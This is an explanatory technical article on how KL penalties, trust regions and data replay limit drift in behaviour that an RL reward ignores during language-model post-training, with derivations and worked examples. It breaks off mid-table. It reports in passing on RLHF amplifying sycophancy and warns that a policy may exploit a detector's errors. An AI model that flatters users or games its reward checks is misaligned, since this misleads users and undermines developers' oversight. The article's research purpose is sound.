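# How KL penalties, replay and trust regions hold unrewarded behaviour in place during reinforcement learning

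## Why does behaviour that the reward ignores change during training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods score a system's outputs with a rule and train the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows from text, to teach it to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The scoring rule covers only part of what the model does. A program that checks the final answer to an algebra problem does not reward brevity, courtesy or refusing dangerous requests, yet all of these can shift while the algebra improves. Researchers limit such shifts in several ways. The most common is to penalize the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. Others are to cap the size of each training step or to mix older material into the new training. How much each method can do depends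 on why the shifts happen.

### Policies, rewards and reference models

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of its token probabilities. In RL, the distribution π is the policy, and the grade for a response is the reward, r(x, y).

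A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides later training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses token by token, which mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against its scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program's tests.

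Lambert shows the combined effect by giving two models the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues into scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through all three kinds of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

To say how far a policy has moved, one needs a fixed point and a measure of distance. The fixed point is the reference model, a frozen earlier version of the policy, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for two distributions p and q is

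KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

in units called nats. It is zero when the two agree, and it is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), averages over responses that the policy writes. Forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over responses that the reference model writes. Suppose the reference model adds a warning to 10% of its answers, the trained policy adds one to 0.1%, and nothing else differs. Reverse KL comes to 0.10 nats and forward KL to 0.37. If the policy drops warnings altogether, reverse KL barely moves (0.105) while forward KL becomes infinite. The mirror case is a policy that does something to which the reference model gives zero probability, and there it is the reverse KL that blows up.

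### What it means for a reward to ignore a property

Let u(y) be any measurable feature of a response y, such as its length in tokens, or 1 if it contains Python code and 0 if it doesn't. A reward is invariant to u if r(x, y) = r(x, y′) for every pair of responses that differ only in u. A checker that scores only the number at the end of a solution is invariant to length, because padding the working doesn't change that number. Length is then an unrewarded property, and drift is a change in its average away from the reference model's value.

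The reward completely ignores a behaviour less often in RLHF than in RLVR. If human raters prefer longer answers, the reward model will probably learn this preference and reward length directly. Lambert mentions length bias as a known problem in RLHF. This bias is a flaw in the reward, which is a different problem from drift in behaviour the reward ignores.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what invariance implies when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the maximum average reward, so a policy that repeats a single correct answer word for word scores the same as one that keeps the full spread of correct answers the pretrained model would have given. Plain policy-gradient training maximises only the average reward, so its objective doesn't favour either policy.

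So the reward offers no resistance to drift. But a flat surface doesn't push anything either, and something else has to start the movement.

### Correlation with what the reward does measure

RL rewards each response as a whole. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in a response carries the same advantage. When a correct answer earns a response a positive advantage, training therefore also reinforces the rest of the response, including behaviour the reward ignores.

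A simple model of training makes this exact. Chen and colleagues describe one update as an exponential reweighting of token probabilities. Apply the same form to whole responses to one prompt, with step size η, and differentiate at η = 0:

π_new(y) = π(y) e^{ηA(y)} / Σ π(y′) e^{ηA(y′)}, so dπ_new(y)/dη = π(y) (A(y) − E[A])

d E[u] / dη = Σ u(y) π(y) (A(y) − E[A]) = Cov(u, A)

The average of u changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the advantage. This covariance can be nonzero even if the reward is invariant to u, meaning that two responses differing only in u get the same reward. The covariance depends on the responses the policy actually writes, and those that differ in u usually also differ in other ways that can affect the reward.

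Answer length, for example, can change even when the reward does not depend on it. Suppose half the responses to a problem are correct and average 400 tokens, while the wrong ones, which tend to skip steps, average 300. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the covariance between advantage and length is 50 tokens, and an update with η = 0.1 lengthens the average response by about 5 tokens. Once every response is correct, the covariance is zero, and the average length stays at 400 instead of returning to 350.

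In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often several models wrote Python code while solving problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. The models could not run the code, so they predicted its output. The reward checked only the final answer.

| Model | Responses with code before RL | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Share of code under correct rewards |
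|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | Rises sharply, later declines |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Falls |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Falls |

The early direction of drift matches the sign of the covariance in all three. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of code later fell back as the model's accuracy in ordinary language improved. This also fits the rule, because the correlation that had favoured code was weakening. The match is only rough evidence, because the rule concerns responses to the same prompt, whereas these accuracies pool all the problems, and a model may well write code more often on the easier ones.

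The same rule describes how the variety of a policy's answers changes. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it equals the average of −ln π(y). Substituting −ln π(y) for u in the rule shows that entropy changes by roughly −Cov(ln π, A), a formula that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work by Cui and colleagues. If the responses that are already likely under the policy are also the ones that earn reward, its answers become less varied.

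The derivation assumes that training can reweight each response freely. A gradient step on a network's weights can't do that.

### Shared parameters

A model uses the same weights for all of its behaviour, so an update computed on algebra prompts also changes how it responds to medical questions or requests for malware. The covariance rule doesn't predict these changes, because training never samples responses to those prompts.

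*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a formula for how training on some inputs changes a model's behaviour on others. For a small learning rate, the change in the model's token probabilities in any context is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes in proportion to its reward and to a similarity factor, the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change made for one input affects the model's output on another. If this factor were zero between algebra and medicine, training on algebra would not change the model's medical answers.

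Tomihari's factor is probably seldom zero. One of its two components is the overlap between feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before choosing a token. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity between different examples was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. Even the least similar pairs were positive, at 0.247 and 0.042. Tomihari proves that when these overlaps are never negative, this component of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. Rewarding a phrasing in one context therefore also pushes the model towards that phrasing in every other context.

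The other component depends on gradients inside the network and can differ between contexts, so the total spillover may be larger or smaller than the feature overlap suggests. The measurements also cover two fairly small models, and they measure only similarity. Direct tests are needed to establish how much a particular habit, such as refusing dangerous requests, shifts.

### Noise and biased updates

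If the reward is a coin flip, its expected covariance with every property is zero, but training still changes the policy.

Sampling error is part of the reason. In a group of 16 responses, high rewards will by chance fall slightly more often on the long responses or on the short ones. The resulting covariance between length and advantage is typically a quarter of the standard deviation of length (one over the square root of 16). Averaging over many prompts shrinks this error but doesn't remove it, so each update still pushes length a little in one direction.

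Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems, giving each response a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, and by 24.1 points when only answers that matched a wrong label were rewarded. Random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also raised accuracy. A probability of zero changed nothing, because GRPO has no learning signal when every response gets the same reward.

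The share of responses containing Python code, which is more relevant to drift, rose from 65.0% to 95.6% under random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy gain to this change. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Random rewards mostly did not help the Llama and OLMo2 models, and some got worse.

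Critics first challenged the accuracy gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the lack of one in Llama, and attributed the difference to contamination, meaning that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, against 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examine the random-reward result among other RL claims, object to the baselines and argue that such training should at least beat what careful prompting achieves without training. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score. In their revised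 abstract of February 2026, they say the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Researchers also dispute the mechanism. That revised abstract attributes the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that cuts off an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. Because the limit is proportional, tokens that were already likely can gain more probability in absolute terms, so random rewards that ought to cancel out end up reinforcing what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the use of code no longer rose and accuracy no longer improved reliably, though some unclipped runs did well by chance.

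Chen and colleagues think clipping is far too rare to teach the model anything. In their runs on the same model, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update outweighs the clipped part by at least 17 to 1. Their unclipped runs often improved. A version of Llama distilled from a stronger reasoning model also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. They did find that clipping affects entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The two camps are closer here than their conclusions suggest, since both observe that clipping narrows the policy under a reward that contains no information.

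Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models are harmed less by mislabelled responses. They calculate that if n of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards remove, on average, n(G − n)/G of the push that correct responses should have received. That amount is the whole push, so on average correct responses get no net encouragement, however strong the model is. The formula explains well why strong models train more smoothly, but less well why any model should improve.

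In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the question using freshly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked test data cannot fully explain the gains. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on a more selective mix of text. They then trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Since the training signal was the same for both, the difference must lie in the starting model. The gains also varied hugely between runs. In one run, the later version's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% after training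 on responses from a model that itself scored 2.5%.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues shows the combined effect of noise and shared parameters. They replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve, and rewarded the responses at random. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

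*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the dispute is still open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and treatment of clipping. But even if all the accuracy gained under random rewards turned out to be memorised or an artefact of prompting, a model's working habits would still have drifted a great deal under a reward that did not depend on them.

### Nothing pulls the property back

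When a rewarded property degrades, the reward falls and later updates tend to restore it, but nothing similar corrects an unrewarded property. Dymetman points out that without a KL penalty, the training objective does not depend on the starting model, so a policy far from that model and a policy close to it are equally good solutions as long as both answer correctly.

Small changes can therefore accumulate over a long run. If noise moves the average response length by half a token per update, in a random direction each time, the typical displacement after 10,000 updates is 50 tokens. With a weak pull that removes 1% of the accumulated displacement at every update, the typical displacement levels off at about 3.5 tokens, however long training continues. Correlation causes more drift than noise because it pushes in the same direction each time, so the displacement grows in proportion to the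 number of updates for as long as the correlation lasts.

Methods for limiting drift, here called anchors, address different causes. A KL penalty subtracts β times the reverse KL from the reward. This adds the missing pull towards the reference model and penalises drift caused by correlation, which would otherwise not reduce the reward. A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, and so limits the harm from a single noisy batch. Pretraining-data mixing adds next-token training on pretraining text to the RL updates, to offset their effect on general language ability through shared parameters. Replay retrains the model on examples of chosen earlier tasks or behaviours to protect them from the same effect.

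## What does a KL penalty guarantee about unrewarded behaviour?

A KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that earn the same average reward. Exactly one policy maximises the penalised reward, and a short formula describes it. That formula gives the average of any feature u of the responses, whether or not the reward measures u.

### The best policy under the penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective: the reward minus β times the reverse KL, averaged over the training prompts. If the policy can choose its distribution separately for each prompt, one can solve the problem one prompt at a time. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is

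J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ( ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials,

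π*(y) = π_ref(y) w(y) / Z, where w(y) = e^{r(y)/β} and Z = Σ π_ref(y) w(y)

The best policy, π*, therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a weight w that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight under the reference model, makes the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call π* the tilted distribution. When β is large, all the weights are close to 1 and π* is close to the reference model, but as β shrinks, most of the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses. A response that the reference model never gives has probability zero under π*, whatever its reward.

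An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the loss from using any other policy:

β ln Z − J(π) = β KL(π || π*)

The right-hand side is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximiser. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence between the policy and π*. Both formulas require Z to be finite, but it can be infinite when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

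### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the weight e^{r/β} is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The weight is then that probability itself, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Under this reading, RL with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is easy to write down but hard to sample from.

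The KL penalty would still be needed with a better reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy without a penalty would produce only the highest-scoring text, or several texts if they tied for the highest score.

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate two kinds of failure. The posterior may be the wrong target, or training may approximate the right target badly. They concede that this view gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

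### Responses with equal reward keep their proportions

Take two responses, y and y′, that earn the same reward. Their weights are equal, so

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)

If the reference model writes a three-line proof twice as often as a ten-line proof, and both earn a reward of 1, then π* also writes the three-line proof twice as often. This is the strongest result in this section. It holds for every β above zero and simultaneously for every feature that doesn't affect the reward, including features nobody has thought to measure.

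Dymetman works out the case of a 0/1 reward in detail. If the reference model succeeds with probability A, then π* succeeds with probability

μ = A e^{1/β} / (1 − A + A e^{1/β})

As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure. Of the policies that never fail, the filtered model has the smallest reverse KL from the reference, −ln A, where A is the reference model's accuracy on the prompt. A model that starts at 20% accuracy on a prompt can therefore reach 100% with a KL of 1.61 nats on that prompt, without changing the relative probabilities of its correct answers.

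The overall average of u can still move, because the balance between successes and failures changes. In the previous section's example, half the responses were correct and averaged 400 tokens, while the wrong ones averaged 300. At β = 1, the success rate under π* is 73% and the average length is 373 tokens, up from 350. As β approaches zero, the average approaches 400. The penalty doesn't undo the drift that comes from correlation with success, but the drift is limited, since the average length under π* never exceeds 400 tokens.

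### How far an unrewarded property moves

The average of u under π* is E_ref[u w] / E_ref[w], where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. Subtracting E_ref[u] leaves a covariance in the numerator:

E_π*[u] − E_ref[u] = Cov_ref(u, w) / E_ref[w]

This covariance gives the total change in u between the reference model and the optimum, whereas the one in the previous section gave the rate of change during one update. Everything on the right-hand side is computed over the reference model's responses, so in principle a developer could estimate the drift before training by sampling and scoring them. At small β, the estimate would need many samples because a few high-reward responses dominate it.

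Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive this formula for RLVR, taking u to be whether a response is safe. They present it as an upper bound on the change in safety, but the proof in their appendix establishes an equality. Any correlation between safety and the weight therefore has its full effect at the optimum, whereas an upper bound would have allowed a smaller change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the result as an equality for any bounded feature.

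For example, suppose the reference model solves a certain problem 20% of the time. Let u be 1 if the response explains its method in plain words. All the failed responses explain their method, but only half the successful ones do, so u is 1 in 90% of responses.

| β | Success rate | Responses with u | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 0.11 |
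| 0.2 | 97% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.61 |

The share of plain-word explanations falls by nearly half, even though the reward does not depend on them and training reaches the exact optimum. In every row, half of the successes and all of the failures still have u, so the share falls only because the failures disappear.

If 90% of the successful responses and 90% of the failed ones had included an explanation of the method, the figure would have stayed at 90% in every row. This follows from Cho and colleagues' result that when safety and success are statistically independent among the reference model's responses to a prompt, the optimum is exactly as safe as the reference model. Zero correlation between a feature and the reward is enough if the reward is always 0 or 1, because the weight then takes only two values. It isn't enough for graded rewards, because the weight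 is an exponential function of the reward, and a feature can be correlated with the weight even when it is uncorrelated with the reward.

Cho and colleagues derive their results from a simplified model of text generation. The policy first picks a "token path", roughly a line of reasoning, and each path has a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. Training changes only how often the policy picks each path. This matches the full optimum if the path determines whether the answer is correct. If it doesn't, the true optimum also shifts probability between right and wrong answers within a path, which could change the path's chance of being safe.

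### Which behaviours move most

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the change as

p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference model's responses that have the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the responses with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Features that appear in about half of the reference model's responses are therefore the most exposed to change, while the frequency of a nearly universal feature changes little unless the few responses without it have much larger weights.

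When the penalty is strong (β large), the change is roughly Cov_ref(u, r)/β, and its direction depends only on whether responses with the feature have a higher average reward than those without it. When the penalty is weak, the highest-reward responses have more influence than the average, and the direction can reverse. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's responses flatter the user. Of these, 90% earn a reward of 0 and 10% earn 1, while all other responses earn 0.3. Flattering responses earn only 0.1 on average, and at β = 1 they fall from 10% to 8.8% of all responses. At β = 0.2, they rise to 28%. A small trial run with a strong penalty could therefore show a change in the opposite direction from a later run with a weak penalty.

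Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They took a set of factual questions containing such beliefs, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored all of them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then drew N responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

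Picking the best of N responses also reweights the reference model's distribution towards high rewards, so the comparison is fair evidence for the mechanism. It doesn't test the formula for π*, because it involved no KL-penalised training. Sycophancy also differs from a feature that the reward ignores, because the reward model favours it.

By the same analysis, subtracting β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with an unwanted feature stops that feature from becoming more common. Among all policies that don't make the feature more common, the corrected optimum is the closest in KL to the uncorrected one. In the plain-words example at β = 0.2, the unwanted feature is the lack of an explanation, and the correction is 0.43. It keeps explanations at exactly 90% and lowers the success rate from 97.4% to 95.4%, which seems a small loss.

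The correction requires someone to know about the feature in advance and build a detector for it. Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's errors. The correction also makes the feature part of the reward, so it does not protect habits that nobody is monitoring.

### Bounds for when the correlation is unknown

A developer who can't estimate the covariance might settle for a worst case. Cho and colleagues offer one based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. For any u between 0 and 1,

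|Δu| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E_ref[ (π*(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ]

The bound is correct but loose. In the example at β = 1, it allows u to change by 51 percentage points, while the actual change is 10. At β = 0.2 it allows 193 points, which is no restriction because u can only range from 0 to 100%. Cho and colleagues report training with β = 0.001 or less. With a 0/1 reward and a β that small, π* is effectively the filtered model and χ² equals (1 − A)/A. The bound then rules out no value of u on any prompt where the reference model succeeds at most half the time.

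A better general bound is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

|Δu| ≤ √(KL/2)

This bound requires only the reverse KL and holds for any policy, optimal or not. In the example, it limits the change to at most 23 points at β = 1 and 85 points at β = 0.2, while the actual changes are 10 and 39 points.

Neither bound helps much with rare behaviour, where the concern is usually relative change. If a policy gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 responses, a rise of five percentage points takes the rate from 0.1% to 5.1%, about a fiftyfold increase. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a serious risk.

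The minimum KL divergence needed to make a behaviour certain is exactly −ln p, where p is its probability under the reference model. For a one-in-1,000 behaviour, that is 6.9 nats. Making the behaviour common requires much less. The policy in the example reached a 97% success rate with a divergence of 1.45 nats, which would be enough to raise a one-in-1,000 behaviour to about 30% of responses.

At the optimum, the protection is much stronger than this. In the example at β = 0.2, π* makes each successful response 4.9 times as likely and every failure less likely. No behaviour can become more than 4.9 times as common, so the one-in-1,000 behaviour stays below 0.5%. The optimum and the damaged policy have the same KL, so a developer who sees only that number can't tell which one training has produced.

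Losing a rare behaviour remains almost free, as with the warnings in the previous section: dropping a one-in-1,000 caveat costs 0.001 nats.

Averaging KL over prompts can hide even larger changes. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000, the policy always produces a behaviour that the reference model produces only once in 1,000 responses, and that the two models match on every other prompt. The KL is 6.9 nats on the affected prompt but averages 0.007 nats over all prompts, which would look like almost no change on a training chart.

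Each nat of divergence from the reference policy subtracts β from the objective, so the optimal policy π* will diverge on a prompt if it gains enough reward there. For example, if a behaviour makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and is the only way to earn a reward of 1, its share under π* is 0.27% at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

### If training stops short of the optimum

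Apart from Pinsker's inequality, these guarantees describe π*, which no training run reaches exactly. For a nearly optimal policy, how far the average of u can be from its value under π* depends heavily on β. The identity for the loss from using another policy, combined with Pinsker's inequality, shows that if a policy's penalised reward is within δ of the best possible, its average of u is within √(δ/(2β)) of the value under π*. At β = 0.2, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a difference of up to 16 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall corresponds to a KL divergence of 10 nats from π*, and the bound puts no limit on u.

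Suppose that, on the problem the reference model solves 20% of the time, it gives one particular correct response a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that collapses to this response has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference model, compared with 1.6 for the filtered model. At β = 0.001, its penalised reward is only 0.0076 lower than the filtered model's. This difference is too small to stand out from the ordinary noise in a reward curve, even though the collapsed policy no longer preserves any of the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses.

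Dymetman adds that π* may lie outside the set of distributions a model can represent, and shows the possible consequences in a toy case that can be calculated exactly. The responses are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy's last symbol depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot copy the first symbol as π* requires.

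The best policy of this restricted kind puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six correct sequences whose digits are not all the same. So even when the optimiser finds the best policy of this kind, sequences with equal reward no longer keep their relative probabilities.

The restricted family contained a policy much nearer to the filtered model, at a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of about 0.37 instead of 0.67. It scored worse on the penalised objective because it succeeded less often. A large language model is far more flexible than this toy, and Dymetman describes the extension to real models as a qualitative prediction, not a proof. Still, any network can learn to repeat one correct answer much more easily than it can learn to reproduce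 the right proportions among thousands of answers.

Sampling is another obstacle, especially for rare responses. RL algorithms for language models directly update a response's probability only when the policy samples it. Zhao and colleagues explain that once training has made an unwanted response rare, the policy seldom samples it again, so its probability falls more and more slowly. They demonstrated this with DistilGPT2, a small language model, which completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. These outputs were short enough for them to calculate the total probability of completions containing words from a list of mostly swear words.

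Standard RL reduced that probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. The paper's method, which searches for low-reward completions and trains against them, kept lowering it at almost the same average reward. Under π*, the probabilities of a common bad response and a rare one with equal reward shrink by the same factor, whereas training on samples reduces the common one first.

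The same problem arises when training estimates the penalty from sampled responses. If the policy has stopped using a caveat, the caveat won't appear in its samples, so the penalty can't directly raise its probability.

### Prompts outside the training set

The objective averages both the reward and the KL over the training prompts, so two policies that agree on every training prompt get the same score, however much they differ on other prompts. The formula for π* therefore applies only to the training prompts.

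Training on mathematics can still change the answers to those other prompts through the shared weights. The penalty on mathematics prompts may reduce these changes by limiting how far the weights move, but the theory does not give the size of that effect.

This gap matters for Cho and colleagues' suggestion that safety and success are independent when a reward is well designed, for instance when it is zero outside the target task. On a prompt where every response earns the same reward, all the weights are equal and π* is identical to the reference model. But this requires the prompt to be in the training set, where the KL term can act on it. Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and tested safety on requests for harmful content. They found little change in harmfulness, which is encouraging, but their theorem covers only the safety of answers to mathematics problems, so it doesn't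 explain this result.

In principle, adding harmful requests to the training prompts and giving every response to them the same reward would close part of the gap. Only the penalty would then favour some responses to those prompts over others, so the exact optimum there would be the reference model's behaviour. Kinds of prompts that nobody thought to include would remain uncovered.

Training can change how an image generator responds to prompts it wasn't trained on. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested a version of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that its developers had trained by RL with a small KL penalty. The reward used an object detector to check which objects were in each picture, as well as their number, colours and positions. None of the 398 test prompts had appeared in training.

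On prompts that asked for a spatial arrangement of objects the detector had never learned to recognise, the share of correct images rose from 22% to 92%. Among the unrewarded features, a standard score of visual appeal stayed at about 5.4 out of 10, but the share of the picture covered by the objects fell from 30% in the original model's images to 17% after training.

The direction of that drift is a little surprising. The study's two automatic judges passed images with large objects more often than images with small ones, so someone applying the covariance rule carelessly would have predicted larger objects. But that correlation pools different prompts, as the code figures in the previous section do. Bhatnagar's comparison also has no version trained without the penalty, so we can't tell what the penalty preserved from what would have stayed the same anyway.

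## How is the penalty applied in practice, and what does it cost in reward?

The formula for π* assumes that training can compute the KL divergence exactly and follow its gradient. This is impossible with a language model because the divergence is a sum over every response the model could write, so developers estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. Some common ways of putting that estimate into the training code produce a different penalty from the intended one, and one way produces no penalty.

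### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Lambert describes the standard method. The policy generates a response, and then both the policy and the frozen reference model compute the log-probability of each token in it. The code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each token and sums the differences over the response to estimate the KL divergence. This requires memory for a second model and an extra pass through it for every response.

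This difference is the simplest of three estimators that practitioners call k1, k2 and k3, after an informal note by the RL researcher John Schulman. For a token to which the policy gives probability π and the reference model gives π_ref, they are

k1 = ln(π/π_ref)

k2 = ½ [ln(π/π_ref)]²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

Suppose only two tokens can come next. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The true reverse KL is 0.51 nats. k1 is 1.61 if the policy samples the first token and −0.59 if it samples the second. These average 0.51, but single estimates vary a lot and can be negative, which a true KL never is. k2 is 1.30 or 0.17, which average 0.73, so it is biased. k3 is 0.81 or 0.21, which average 0.51, the true KL. It is also never negative and varies less than k1.

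k3 therefore looks like the best way to measure the KL divergence, which is why GRPO uses it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that its variance can become infinite when the two distributions have very different tails. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* offers another way to reduce the noise in k1, Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. But Liu and colleagues mainly object to judging estimators by their accuracy, because training uses only the gradient of the penalty, never its value.

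### In the reward or in the loss

The KL estimate can go in either the reward or the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, usually subtracts β times the k1 estimate from the reward and treats this penalty as a fixed number, like the rest of the reward. GRPO adds β times the k3 estimate to the loss and differentiates through it.

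The two placements are not equivalent. The average of an estimator k depends on the policy's weights in two ways, because the weights affect both the value of k for a given response and how often the policy writes that response:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇ln π]

Automatic differentiation can't propagate gradients through the sampling step. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating the estimate in the loss therefore gives only the first term of the gradient. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second term.

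For k1, the first term is the average of ∇ln π, which is Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The reference model therefore has no effect on the average gradient when k1 is in the loss, and the penalty adds only noise. If k1 is in the reward instead, the second term is the whole gradient, so the policy gets the correct reverse-KL penalty.

Differentiating k2 gives ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π, which is exactly what k1 in the reward contributes. The biased estimator produces the right gradient.

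Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ln π. The 1 averages to zero as before, which leaves −Σ π_ref ∇ln π, and this is the gradient of KL(reference || policy). GRPO's usual penalty thus pulls on the forward KL, although the published objective contains the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", because they name the two the other way round.)

### The pull on a single token

Each of these gradients is ∇ln π, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely, multiplied by a number called the pull. Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so a positive pull lowers the token's probability and a negative pull raises it. Here is the pull for three tokens.

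| Policy probability | Reference probability | k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.2 | −499 | 493 |

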